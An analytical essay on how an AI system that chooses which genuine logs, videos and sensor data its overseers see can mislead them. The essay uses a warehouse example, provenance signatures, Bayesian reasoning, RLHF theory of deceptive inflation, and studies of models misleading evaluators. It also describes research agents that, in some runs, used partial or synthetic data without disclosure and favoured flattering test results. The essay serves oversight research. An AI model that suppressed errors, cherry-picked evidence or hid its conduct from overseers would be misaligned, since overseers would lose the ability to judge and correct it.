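# When an Untrusted AI System Chooses Which Logs, Recordings and Sensor Feeds Its Overseers Inspect

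## What it means for an AI system to choose the evidence about itself

AI systems now work for long stretches with little supervision, and they produce more logs, transcripts, video and sensor readings than anyone could read. Their overseers therefore judge them from a small part of that material, often chosen by the system being judged or by another copy of its underlying model. Even if every item they see is real, the overseers may still draw wrong conclusions about what the system did.

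Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse. It directs the forklifts, schedules the shifts and manages the cameras, which produce 10,000 recordings a month. A safety manager has time to watch 100 of them. She cannot search the archive herself, so she asks the system for 100 recordings, and it sends them. They are unedited, and none shows a breach of the safety rules. What she can conclude about the other 9,900 depends on how the system chose these 100, and she cannot learn that by watching them more closely.

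The *curator* is the AI system, which chooses which genuine items reach the people who judge it and never invents or alters any. The *overseer* is the person or team who judges the system, here the safety manager. The *record* is everything that exists about the system's conduct, here all 10,000 recordings plus whatever logs and sensor readings the site keeps. The system is *untrusted*, meaning that it may be behaving perfectly but the overseer can't assume so, since her inspection is meant to find out.

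### Where the selection happens

An AI system that runs a site influences what gets recorded, so it selects evidence long before anyone asks it for footage. This is less visible than choosing which hundred files to send from an archive. If the warehouse system gives its riskiest jobs to forklifts in an aisle that no camera covers, overseers will have no footage of those jobs even if the system hands over every recording.

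The AI system may also influence which data the site keeps. Storage costs money, and many software operators keep only a fraction of the data their systems emit. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, describes a common method called tail sampling. The software waits until a request has finished, checks the whole trace (the step-by-step account of how the request moved through the system), and exports it only if it meets preset criteria. A developer might keep only traces with errors or long delays. This rule is sensible for debugging but poor for supervision, because a forklift that takes a forbidden short cut finishes early and reports no error, so its trace would be discarded.

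Even if the footage was recorded and kept, an overseer looking for problems still depends on the system's index. If she searches for "collision" but the system has filed most of the relevant footage under "contact event", she might find only four of the forty clips. Or she might get all forty, with the bad ones on the sixth page of results, and stop looking after the second. If she reads a weekly summary instead, the system has chosen which two of many thousands of log lines to quote.

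Camera coverage and retention rules determine what the record contains, whereas search, ranking and summaries work on a record that already exists. An overseer who distrusts a search result can, at least in principle, check the archive herself, but she cannot recover footage that no camera took.

Fieldwork on people who supervise AI agents suggests that an overseer mostly can't refuse all this help and read the record herself. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, draws on observation of a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine laboratory tasks. It illustrates the amount of reading with an example from another study, of Magentic-One, a system in which five specialised agents work together. Researchers asked the system which two cities, of those where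 US presidents were born, lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer. To check their steps, a user would have had to read a log of 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour.

The volume of information is one problem. Another, according to Passi and Singh, is that the information is scattered across plans, action traces, tool calls, memory and context. Users who have all of it often still cannot say why an agent chose a tool, why it relaxed a constraint, or why one agent's reply counted as authoritative for the others. Supervising an agent while it runs is even harder, because the user has to deal with the same amount of information under time pressure. Builders tend to display what is easy to display, such as a scrolling list of tool calls, which does little to help a user notice that the agent has just accepted false information.

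Passi and Singh conclude that builders should take a "curated approach to transparency" and show each user the information most useful at that moment, with detailed traces for an expert on a high-stakes task and alerts and short summaries for a novice. They also warn that builders must design the after-the-fact audit themselves and must not delegate it further to the agent. Both pieces of advice seem right, but the first makes the second harder to follow, because choosing what is useful to each user across thousands of runs requires fast judgement, and a language model is the obvious candidate for that job. Their evidence comes from a small number of cases and concerns ordinary mistakes by agents that nobody suspected of hiding anything. It supports the claim that overseers need someone to select information for them, but it doesn't measure how often the selection misleads.

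A scientist at the laboratory, referred to as Ryo, chose the evidence himself when he oversaw an agent working with video of walking flies. He checked a plot of the front left and front right legs rather than trying to follow everything the agent did. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so two traces that failed to alternate would mean that something had already gone wrong. Ryo also ignored nearly all of the data, but the agent had no say in which part he looked at.

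### Authenticity, completeness and representativeness

There are three properties that an overseer might want from her evidence, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An item is *authentic* if it is what it is presented as and nobody has altered it since it was recorded. A body of evidence is *complete* if nothing is missing from it. This applies both to the record (did every recording the cameras made reach the archive?) and to the answer to a request (if an overseer asks for all footage of bay 3 on Tuesday, does she get all of it?). The items she inspects are *representative* if they resemble the whole record in the respects that matter for her judgement.

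Authenticity is a property of individual items, but completeness and representativeness are properties of sets, so an overseer can't judge them by inspecting any single item. A set can also have one without the other. A hundred recordings drawn at random from 10,000 will usually be fairly representative but far from complete. All the month's footage of the staff canteen is a complete answer to a request for canteen footage, but it isn't representative if the safety manager wants to learn about forklifts.

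Engineers who monitor software have met the same distinction while trying to cut costs. Sampling, filtering and aggregating all reduce the amount of data, but OpenTelemetry recommends sampling because the other two give up representativeness, which its documentation defines as the principle that a smaller group can accurately represent a larger one. A filter keeps items because of what they contain, so the share of errors or violations among the kept items can't be used to estimate their share in the whole. Tail sampling that selects for errors has the same problem.

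In one case from the laboratory fieldwork, an agent got representativeness wrong when comparing how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The scientists expected it to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. Instead, it took one fly with plenty of labelled data and in effect copied its numbers to the rest. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the output fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The team found only when they reviewed the agent's steps that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The fly's data were authentic, but data from a slow fly would have been just as authentic and would have given the wrong answer. Whether a sample is representative depends on how it was chosen, not on whether the result happens to be right.

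### What a signature certifies

Authenticity has by far the best tools of the three properties. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for attaching a verifiable history to photographs, video, audio and documents. The non-technical name for such a history is a Content Credential.

In outline, a camera that supports the standard computes a cryptographic hash of each recording, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. It bundles the hash with statements about the device and any edits, then signs the bundle with a private key. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks that the key belongs to a signer on a list of trusted parties. If both checks pass, the viewer knows that the file has not changed since it was signed and whose key signed it.

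The second piece of knowledge matters a lot because trust decisions in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (version 2.3, December 2025), rest on the identity of the signer. The manager's check shows that the camera produced the file if the camera's own hardware holds the key. If the warehouse system holds the key, the check shows only that the warehouse system signed the file, which is much less useful when that system is the one under inspection.

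A C2PA validator establishes only that the provenance statements belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering". C2PA's guiding principles prohibit value judgments in the specification about whether provenance data are good or bad. In its explainer for general readers, C2PA says that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true" and that the technology is not a cure-all for misinformation.

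Suppose the curator in the warehouse sends its hundred recordings, each with a credential signed by the camera that made it. The manager's software checks every hash and signature, and all of them pass because the recordings are genuine. But the software never checks the other 9,900 recordings, so the result would be the same whether the curator chose the hundred at random or searched the archive for the most flattering ones. Stronger cryptography would not help, because none of the recordings is forged.

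According to the standard's explainer, provenance is not always complete, in the sense that a file's history may not list every edit to that file. If someone crops a picture with a tool that doesn't support the standard, for example, the crop may go unrecorded. This is a different problem from whole pictures being missing.

The specification's other provision, which comes closer, lets a signer bind a collection of files with one credential that lists a hash for each. But the list does not have to cover every file in the folder, and C2PA notes that an adversary could therefore add files without breaking the binding. A signer can also leave files out. A credential over a hundred recordings fixes the contents of those hundred, but it is just as valid if they came from a folder of 10,000. Proving that nothing is missing requires a separate mechanism that fixes the contents of the record before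 anybody selects from it.

C2PA designed Content Credentials to deal with doctored or unattributed pictures, and they work as they should against doctoring, so this limitation is not a fault in them. An overseer goes wrong only if she takes a hundred passed checks as evidence that the AI system's selection is representative, which the checks don't test.

### Cut clips, blind cameras and omissions

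A curator that only selects evidence does not fabricate, alter or delete it, though the line between selecting and tampering can be hard to draw in particular cases. Fabricating means making an item that records no real event, altering means changing a genuine item, and deleting means removing an item from the record so that nobody can find it later. Agents with write access to their own logs may be able to delete items this way. A workable test is to imagine that the overseer later gets the full record. The curator only selected if that record contains everything it showed her, unchanged, and everything it withheld.

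Suppose a camera records a forklift speeding towards a walkway, and the curator sends a clip that stops two seconds before the forklift crosses it with a worker in the way. Every frame in the clip is real, but C2PA's vocabulary suggests that the clip is an altered recording rather than a selection of frames. The specification treats a shortened audio stream as a new, derived file, and it has separate labels for trimming the start or end of a recording and for removing a stretch from the middle. The cut file would also no longer match the camera's original hash, so the curator would have to issue a new credential, and whoever signs it vouches for the cut.

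The better answer, I think most readers would agree, turns on what the clip claims to be.

A curator that shows a two-minute excerpt is selecting part of a recording if it labels the excerpt as one and points to the full recording in the archive, but it is altering the evidence if it presents the excerpt as the whole recording. The standard has a field in which the signer can declare that the listed edits are the only ones, and software should treat a missing declaration as a sign that there may be others. This helps an overseer who checks for the declaration, but not if the curator controls when the camera starts and stops. The curator can then end the recording before a forklift reaches the walkway, and the file will have a valid signature and no edits to declare.

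Pointing a camera away from an event is the extreme case of selection, because it happens before any recording exists. The curator has withheld nothing, and even an overseer with the full record would find nothing missing from it, so the test above does not detect this kind of selection. A record can contain every recording that the cameras made and still be a poor guide to what happened in the building. Only a source of evidence outside the curator's control would show what the record leaves out.

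In a fair summary, the curator condenses a month of trips into two pages. Each sentence is accurate and the proportions are about right, but the summary leaves out one near miss among thousands of uneventful trips. It therefore fails the manager, who was reading it to learn about near misses. The curator has only selected evidence, not fabricated it, unless it adds a sentence such as "no incidents occurred", which would be a lie. An honest random sample would probably omit the near miss too, since 100 recordings drawn from 10,000 would include it only one time in a hundred. Omitting a rare event is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The evidence is stronger when the record holds many violations and the overseer sees none.

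### A hundred clean recordings

Suppose the overseer considers two cases equally likely before she watches any of the warehouse's 10,000 recordings. In the good case, none of them shows a violation, and in the bad case, 500 do. She then watches 100 recordings and finds no violations.

If she drew them at random, this is strong evidence. In the good case a clean hundred is certain. In the bad case each draw has about a 95% chance of coming up clean, and a hundred clean draws in a row have a chance of about 0.0058. Bayes' rule gives

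$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{100 clean})=\frac{0.5\times 0.0058}{0.5\times 0.0058+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.006$$

so the probability of the bad case falls from 50% to about 0.6%.

If a curator that avoids showing violations picked the hundred recordings, they are certain to be clean in both the good case and the bad case, because even in the bad case the curator has 9,500 clean recordings to choose from. Since the result is equally likely in both cases, the probability stays at 50%.

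Other rules of selection give other answers, from the same hundred recordings:

| Rule of selection | Chance of 100 clean, good case | Chance of 100 clean, bad case | Probability of the bad case afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1 | 0.0058 | 0.6% |
| Curator avoids violations | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Curator sends violations first | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Curator hand-picks clean recordings only in the bad case, and otherwise opens the archive | 0 | 1 | 100% |

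The overseer hopes for a curator that sends violations first, and if she could be sure she had one, she would do better than with a random draw. With a curator that avoids violations, watching more doesn't help until the 9,501st recording, when the curator has run out of clean ones. She could watch 1,000 recordings, or 9,000, and still be at 50%.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies the general problem in human institutions such as drug regulators and merger authorities, which make decisions using data that an interested party submits. It starts from the premise that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. In Gao's model, the sender can submit any dataset that contains, for each kind of outcome, no more observations than the sender holds. The sender can therefore drop observations to imitate whatever proportions a better state of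 the world would have produced. The only drawback for the sender is that the trimmed dataset is smaller, and the receiver can see its size. The warehouse manager loses even that check, because she can watch only 100 recordings and asked for that many, and the curator can supply 100 clean ones in either case.

Overseers who update only on the evidence an AI system shows them can go wrong because they ignore how the system chose it. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, analyses this mistake through puzzles such as Monty Hall, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows has no prize behind it. A player who considers only that the prize is not behind that door thinks the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide it. A player who also considers how the host chose the door sees that switching wins two times in three. Grünwald and Halpern say that the first player conditions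 in a "naive" space, which contains only the possible locations of the prize, while the second uses a "sophisticated" space that also includes the host's behaviour.

They also discuss an exact condition, known in statistics as *coarsening at random*, for when the naive method is safe. It requires that the chance of receiving a given observation be the same in every possible world compatible with that observation. In the warehouse, a random draw meets this condition because any particular hundred recordings are as likely to come up in one world as in another, so the overseer may reason from the clean recordings alone. The condition fails if a curator picks at random among the clean hundreds. In the bad case, only about one in 173 of the possible hundreds is free of violations, so the curator has 173 times fewer to choose from than in the good case and picks any given clean hundred 173 times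 as often. The naive overseer gets her 0.6% by accounting for how rare clean hundreds are, but she leaves out the curator's higher chance of picking each one, which exactly cancels that rarity.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows that the strength of a true report as evidence depends on how the speaker chose what to report. In its example, a coin is biased to land heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before looking, the probability that the coin favours heads is about 89%. If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is about 6%. If the speaker always names three heads when there are at least three, the probability is about 59%. Yudkowsky argues that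 the listener must condition on the fact that a speaker with a particular algorithm made the statement, not just on its content.

An overseer usually doesn't know the algorithm. Grünwald and Halpern concede that this often makes the larger space hard to use, because it may be unclear what probabilities to put on the host's or the jailer's choices. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) develops rules for updating when the selection mechanism is unknown. In the warehouse, even a little doubt about the curator makes clean recordings much weaker evidence. Suppose the manager is 99% confident that the curator draws at random and gives 1% to its avoiding violations, whichever case is true. After a hundred clean recordings, the probability of the bad case is about 1.5%, against 0.6% with no doubt. If she is only 90% confident, it is about 9.5%. Until the curator runs out of clean recordings, watching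 more of them can't bring these figures below roughly 1% and 9%, because those limits depend on how well she knows the curator.

Yudkowsky warns against taking this too far and dismissing any unwelcome evidence because somebody filtered it, and his warning applies to overseers. A hundred clean recordings picked by the system do show that the warehouse has at least a hundred, though that may be of little use. The discount for selection applies only to evidence in the system's favor. If a single authentic recording shows a violation, the good case is false, no matter who picked the recording or why.

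## Why a system might hide evidence without making any up

A safety manager learns nothing from a hundred clean recordings if the system that chose them avoids showing violations. The system might plan to hide them, but it can also learn to avoid showing them without any plan, if its developers train it on the verdicts of people who see only part of what it does.

Suppose the developers of the warehouse system adjust it each month to raise the score that the manager gives after watching her recordings. Some adjustments make the forklifts drive more safely. Others move risky jobs into the aisle without a camera, or rank calm footage higher in the search results. The training procedure keeps all of these adjustments because they all raise the score. The system doesn't need a concept of the manager for this to happen, let alone a wish to mislead her.

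The same pressure could in principle produce forged recordings. But the manager can check a forgery, and a failed signature would bring the system a heavy penalty, whereas an omission gives her nothing to check. If overseers test mainly for authenticity, training should favour leaving things out over making things up. This prediction comes from reasoning about incentives, not from measurement.

### Rewards from a partial view

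Much of the relevant theory concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Earlier mathematical analyses of RLHF assumed that the people comparing outputs see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when they see only part of it.

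In their model, an AI system passes through a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true return $G(\vec s)$, which is the total reward a fully informed person would give it. The person who actually judges the system sees only observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, such as the lines of a log file. She forms a belief $B$ about which sequences could lie behind them and values the run at its expected return under that belief:

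$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\mathbf{E}_{\vec s'\sim B(\cdot\mid \vec O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s')\big]$$

The human evaluator tends to pick whichever of two runs she values more, and she does so more reliably when the gap is wider. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if they reflected the true return, $G$. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation and she makes unlimited comparisons, RLHF instead learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, the return as it looks to her, up to a constant that makes no difference. The trained system therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, rather than $J$, the average of $G$.

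She can err in two directions. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short; each is zero if the error goes the other way. With these quantities, Lang and colleagues define two failures of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) relative to some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better to the person, and she overrates it more.
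- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower $J$. She underrates it less, but it does a worse job. An example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

By their main theorem, a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. "Deceptive" does not imply intention here. The definition of deception they adopt requires only that a system systematically cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so a program with no understanding of people could meet it.

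### An error message that never reaches the log

In the paper's deliberately small running example, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets programs compute on the card. The person sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or run the same command with a suffix that discards error messages. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, plus a penalty $r$ if the agent hid the failure.

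A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error message. The person's *suspicion*, $p_H$, is the probability she assigns to the hidden failure when she sees such a log. The values below are for $r=1$ and $p_H=0.5$.

| What the agent did after the drivers | What the log shows | True value | Value to the person |
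|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| Logged attempt, success | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Logged attempt, failure | Drivers and a CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Errors suppressed, success | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Errors suppressed, failure | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

Suppressing errors makes no difference to the log when the installation succeeds, so only failures matter. The person values a visible failure at −4 and an ambiguous log at $1-p_H(5+r)$. Suppression therefore pays whenever

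$$1-p_H(5+r)>-4,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$ the threshold is about 83%, so even a person who thinks a quiet log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure still trains the agent to hide failures. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, a logged attempt is worth 3.5 points on average, and she estimates its value correctly. An attempt with suppressed errors is worth 3 points on average, but she estimates 4.5. Suppressing the errors is therefore a case of deceptive inflation, with an overestimate of 1.5 points.

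The more the evaluator minds concealment, the less suspicion it takes to deter the agent from suppressing logs. At $r=20$, a suspicion above 20% is enough, because she then marks down an ambiguous log heavily. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on the choices of an artificial evaluator, and the agents switched from suppressing logs to logging normally at exactly the threshold the formula predicts.

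Too much suspicion can also lead the agent to choose worse actions. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should stop after the drivers, for 1 point, since an attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But if the person's suspicion is 90%, she values the honest drivers-only log at −4.4. Training then favours the logged attempt over stopping, even though the attempt will probably fail, so her distrust causes overjustification.

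In a variant of the example, the person may take silence in the log as a sign of success. The agent must install Python and may also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log reports only errors by default, but the agent can switch on detailed logging, which the person dislikes reading. Suppose the installation works half the time and she deducts 1 point for the long log. If she is more than 30% confident that silence means success, training favours an agent that never tries to install NumPy and gets credit for the silence. Below 30%, it favours an agent that produces the long log. A safety manager who takes an absence of incident reports to mean there were no incidents is in much the same position.

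In the CUDA example, the hidden error message never gets into the log, so the case is closer to the camera that points away from the aisle than to the curator who picks a hundred files. The theory covers the curator equally well, because it only requires that different conduct can lead to the same observations.

An obvious remedy is to give the training procedure information about what the person could see and what she believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a bad policy. It produced the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the error-suppression setting with 50% suspicion. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the person's choices can't show how she would value each case separately. A reward function that wildly overvalues success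 with suppressed errors can therefore fit all her choices. The remedy also requires accurate knowledge of her beliefs, which vary from person to person.

### A helpful assistant that withholds

The agent in the installation example optimizes a learned score that has drifted from what the person wants. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that shares the person's goals will not always show her everything. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Each may also see things that the other doesn't.

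The paper counts an action by the assistant as *interfering with observations* if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but given the person strictly more information. One signal is strictly more informative than another if someone who had the first could generate the second from it without knowing the true state, but not the reverse.

In the clearest example, a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, of which there are ten, and will install one from the list. Only some of them work with her other software. The assistant knows which, but she doesn't, and it can influence her choice only by removing versions from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible ones. This counts as interference under the definition because the assistant could have shown her the full list without any penalty, yet every optimal pair of strategies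 for her and the assistant requires removing them.

The result seems to conflict with a classic theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of single acts. A person who knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. When interference is judged by the whole policy, there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids it. This relies on her knowing the policy, which an overseer of an untrusted system usually doesn't.

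In the CUDA case, the assistant withholds evidence because it has private information that it can't communicate to the person. If it could communicate with the person without limit, or if it had no private information, there would always be an optimal solution in which it doesn't interfere with any evidence.

An assistant may also withhold evidence to find out what a person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, both with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and it doesn't know which she prefers. If it disguises one of the two machines as a graphics machine, her choice reveals her preference. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly. It also disappears if she acts optimally, but here that would mean using her choice between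 two near-identical machines as a code for her preference, which few people would think to do. The incentive remains if the assistant can send messages to her but she can't send any back.

(Disguising a machine goes further than a curator may go in the sense used here, since it alters what she sees. The CUDA list is pure selection.)

Finally, an assistant may withhold evidence because people make mistakes. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person must choose between two settings for a command, one worthless and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points. A short summary tells her which setting is better, and a long manual page also tells her by how much. They assume that she errs more often when the options look close in value. With her reliability parameter set to 1, she scores about 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the manual sometimes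 tells her that the stakes are small and she then chooses carelessly. The assistant therefore has a reason to hide the manual. This incentive depends on her erring in this particular way, and better communication doesn't remove it, since neither side knows anything the other couldn't.

To see how these pressures trade off, they simulated a choice among five products, with 30,000 trials per setting. Each product's worth is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The assistant can hide up to four products, and the person sees the first number for each product left visible. The assistant sees the second number for some products.

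When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As her choices became more reliable, hiding products had a greater downside because it destroyed information she could have used. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. Hiding became more worthwhile as the assistant knew more that she didn't, up to a point.

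### What an omission shows about intent

Suppose the manager discovers that the curator held back forty clips tagged as near misses. The curator may have been hiding real incidents. Or a faulty sensor on one forklift may have raised false alarms all month, and the curator dropped the clips so that the manager could spend her time on real incidents. A helpful curator and a concealing one could have sent her the same hundred recordings, so the omission alone doesn't prove bad intent. It is evidence of bad intent only to the extent that a misbehaving curator would have been more likely than a helpful one to leave the clips out.

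The theorems suggest that a curator that can attach a note ("forty clips left out, faulty sensor on forklift 12") has no need to withhold clips silently in order to pass on what it knows. If it can attach a note and still leaves the clips out without comment, the innocent explanation is weaker, though still possible. Emmons and colleagues caution that in practice communication takes people time and effort, and that the two sides may fail to understand each other. They suggest that developers could make systems disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

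An assistance game also differs from an inspection because it assumes that the assistant shares the person's goals. The person decides which software to install or which product to pick, but never has to decide whether to trust the assistant. An overseer still has to determine whether the system shares their goals. If they start by assuming it does, they can conclude that a well-meaning system might have withheld the clips, but not that this system meant well.

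Both models are simplified. They have only a handful of states, the people in them hold exact probabilities and make errors according to a formula, and the AI systems optimise perfectly. Lang and colleagues concede that nobody forms beliefs about complete sequences of states in a complex environment, and Emmons and colleagues note that computing an optimal pair of strategies is intractable in general. Neither model can be used to estimate how often real training leads AI systems to withhold evidence.

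A defender might reply that they would not dismiss the models for this reason, which is a good but limited reply.

If an honest run and a dishonest one leave the same log, a person who sees only the log has no basis for scoring them differently, however rational or careless she is. Training on her scores therefore can't teach a system to prefer the honest run. This is true even if the optimiser is imperfect and the probabilities are inexact.

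### Omission and selective reporting in trained models

There is less evidence from real models than there is theory, and the best-known experiment has serious problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with RLHF. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

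After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs they approved also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1% on the story task with a reward model built for that task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

Some of the persuasion came from selection. The story model picked out genuine fragments of the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these misled even evaluators who checked them against the story. But the model also invented quotations and statistics, and the approval figures don't separate the two, so they don't measure the effect of cherry-picking alone. The programming experiment is closer to rewarding a system based on a partial view of its work. Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34, to imitate evaluators who wrote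 only a few simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the earlier paper's code and found that the reward model for the story task never saw the story. The model in training saw only the opening, which in about 86–88% of cases was too short to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. They reran one of the two story set-ups with a newer model and gave both the trained model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

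The critique also has limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, in which they found that the set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the effect under realistic conditions.

The dispute supports the theory only in part. The misleading behaviour appeared when the judge couldn't see the story and vanished when it could, so a blind judge may be necessary for the effect. But it was not sufficient when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed near chance in that rerun, yet the misleading pattern did not return.

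Researchers can study selective reporting more directly in systems that carry out research by themselves, because these systems run many experiments and write up a few. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can turn a research question into a finished paper without human help. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

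One test examined how a system decides which of its experiments to report. In machine learning, good practice is to choose among methods by their results on training and validation data and to use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments ranked from best to worst and reversed only the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. If the systems were selecting without using test results, their choices should not have changed. But both systems shifted towards candidates with strong test results, even when their other results were weak. The reported number can be genuine and still overstate how well the method works, because the system picked it for being high.

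Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately reported only the flattering measures of performance. But some of the systems' papers left out facts that a reader would need. In one of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the data provided and slightly exceeded the highest score that honest use of the full data should allow. In another, it made up a synthetic dataset, which it justified in its logs as a way to work faster. Neither run's paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or synthetic data in five runs and sometimes failed to mention it. Luo and colleagues attribute this to internal feedback that favours quick routes to a high score, a cause that requires no plan to deceive.

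The choice of benchmarks is a purer case of selection, and not all of it was self-serving. Offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty in random order, Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. Because the order was random, this rule did not favor easy datasets, but a reader who assumed that the system had picked them for their relevance would be wrong. The AI Scientist v2, by contrast, chose from the easiest group of datasets more often when its instructions included earlier methods' best scores, which were higher for easier datasets. That group made up 18.0% of its choices without the scores and 47.1% with them.

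These experiments differ from the warehouse case because the systems were selecting results for a paper rather than evidence for someone judging their own conduct. Both systems are also old by the standards of the field. Still, the experiments show that ordinary design choices, such as a score that includes test results, can produce selective reports from genuine data.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an outsider could detect these flaws by having a language model look for them, first with only the finished paper and then with the logs and code as well. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code. They could supply complete logs because they had run the systems themselves, whereas a journal would have to trust the person or AI system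 that prepared the submission to do so.

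## Whether a sceptical reviewer can infer what was left out

An overseer who knows that an AI system picks its own evidence can reason that the system would have shown better evidence if it had any, and can think worse of the system for whatever is missing. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning for more than forty years, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In the simplest case, a seller gains nothing by hiding evidence from buyers who reason this way.

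### How hiding unravels

The classic result comes from two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. Suppose an outside inspector grades the warehouse's safety every month from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the safety manager considers all five grades equally likely. The inspector gives a signed certificate of the grade to the AI system that runs the site. The system can forward the certificate to the manager or keep it, but can't change it. If nothing arrives, the manager makes her best guess at the grade. The system acts to make her guess as high as possible.

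Start with the assumption that the system keeps the certificate whatever the grade. Its silence then tells the manager nothing, so she guesses the average, 3. But a system with a 4 or a 5 would do better to forward its certificate. If it does, silence can only mean a 1, a 2 or a 3, and her guess drops to 2. Now a 3 is worth forwarding as well, and so on down:

| Grades the system withholds | Manager's guess when nothing arrives | Grades now worth forwarding |
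|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this *unravelling*. In the end the system withholds only the worst grade, which gains it nothing because the manager reads silence as a 1. She therefore learns every grade, even though nobody forced the system to disclose any. The steps don't have to happen month by month, as long as both sides can think them through.

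Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, names some of the assumptions behind the result: both sides know that the sender has private information, disclosing it costs nothing, and the receiver can verify it. The certificate example also assumes that one document proves everything the manager wants to know, that she knows which way the system wants to push her guess, and that she infers the worst when nothing arrives.

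A curator that never alters an item satisfies the verification condition. The remaining conditions are much harder to satisfy when there are 10,000 recordings and the manager can watch only 100.

### Evidence that may not exist

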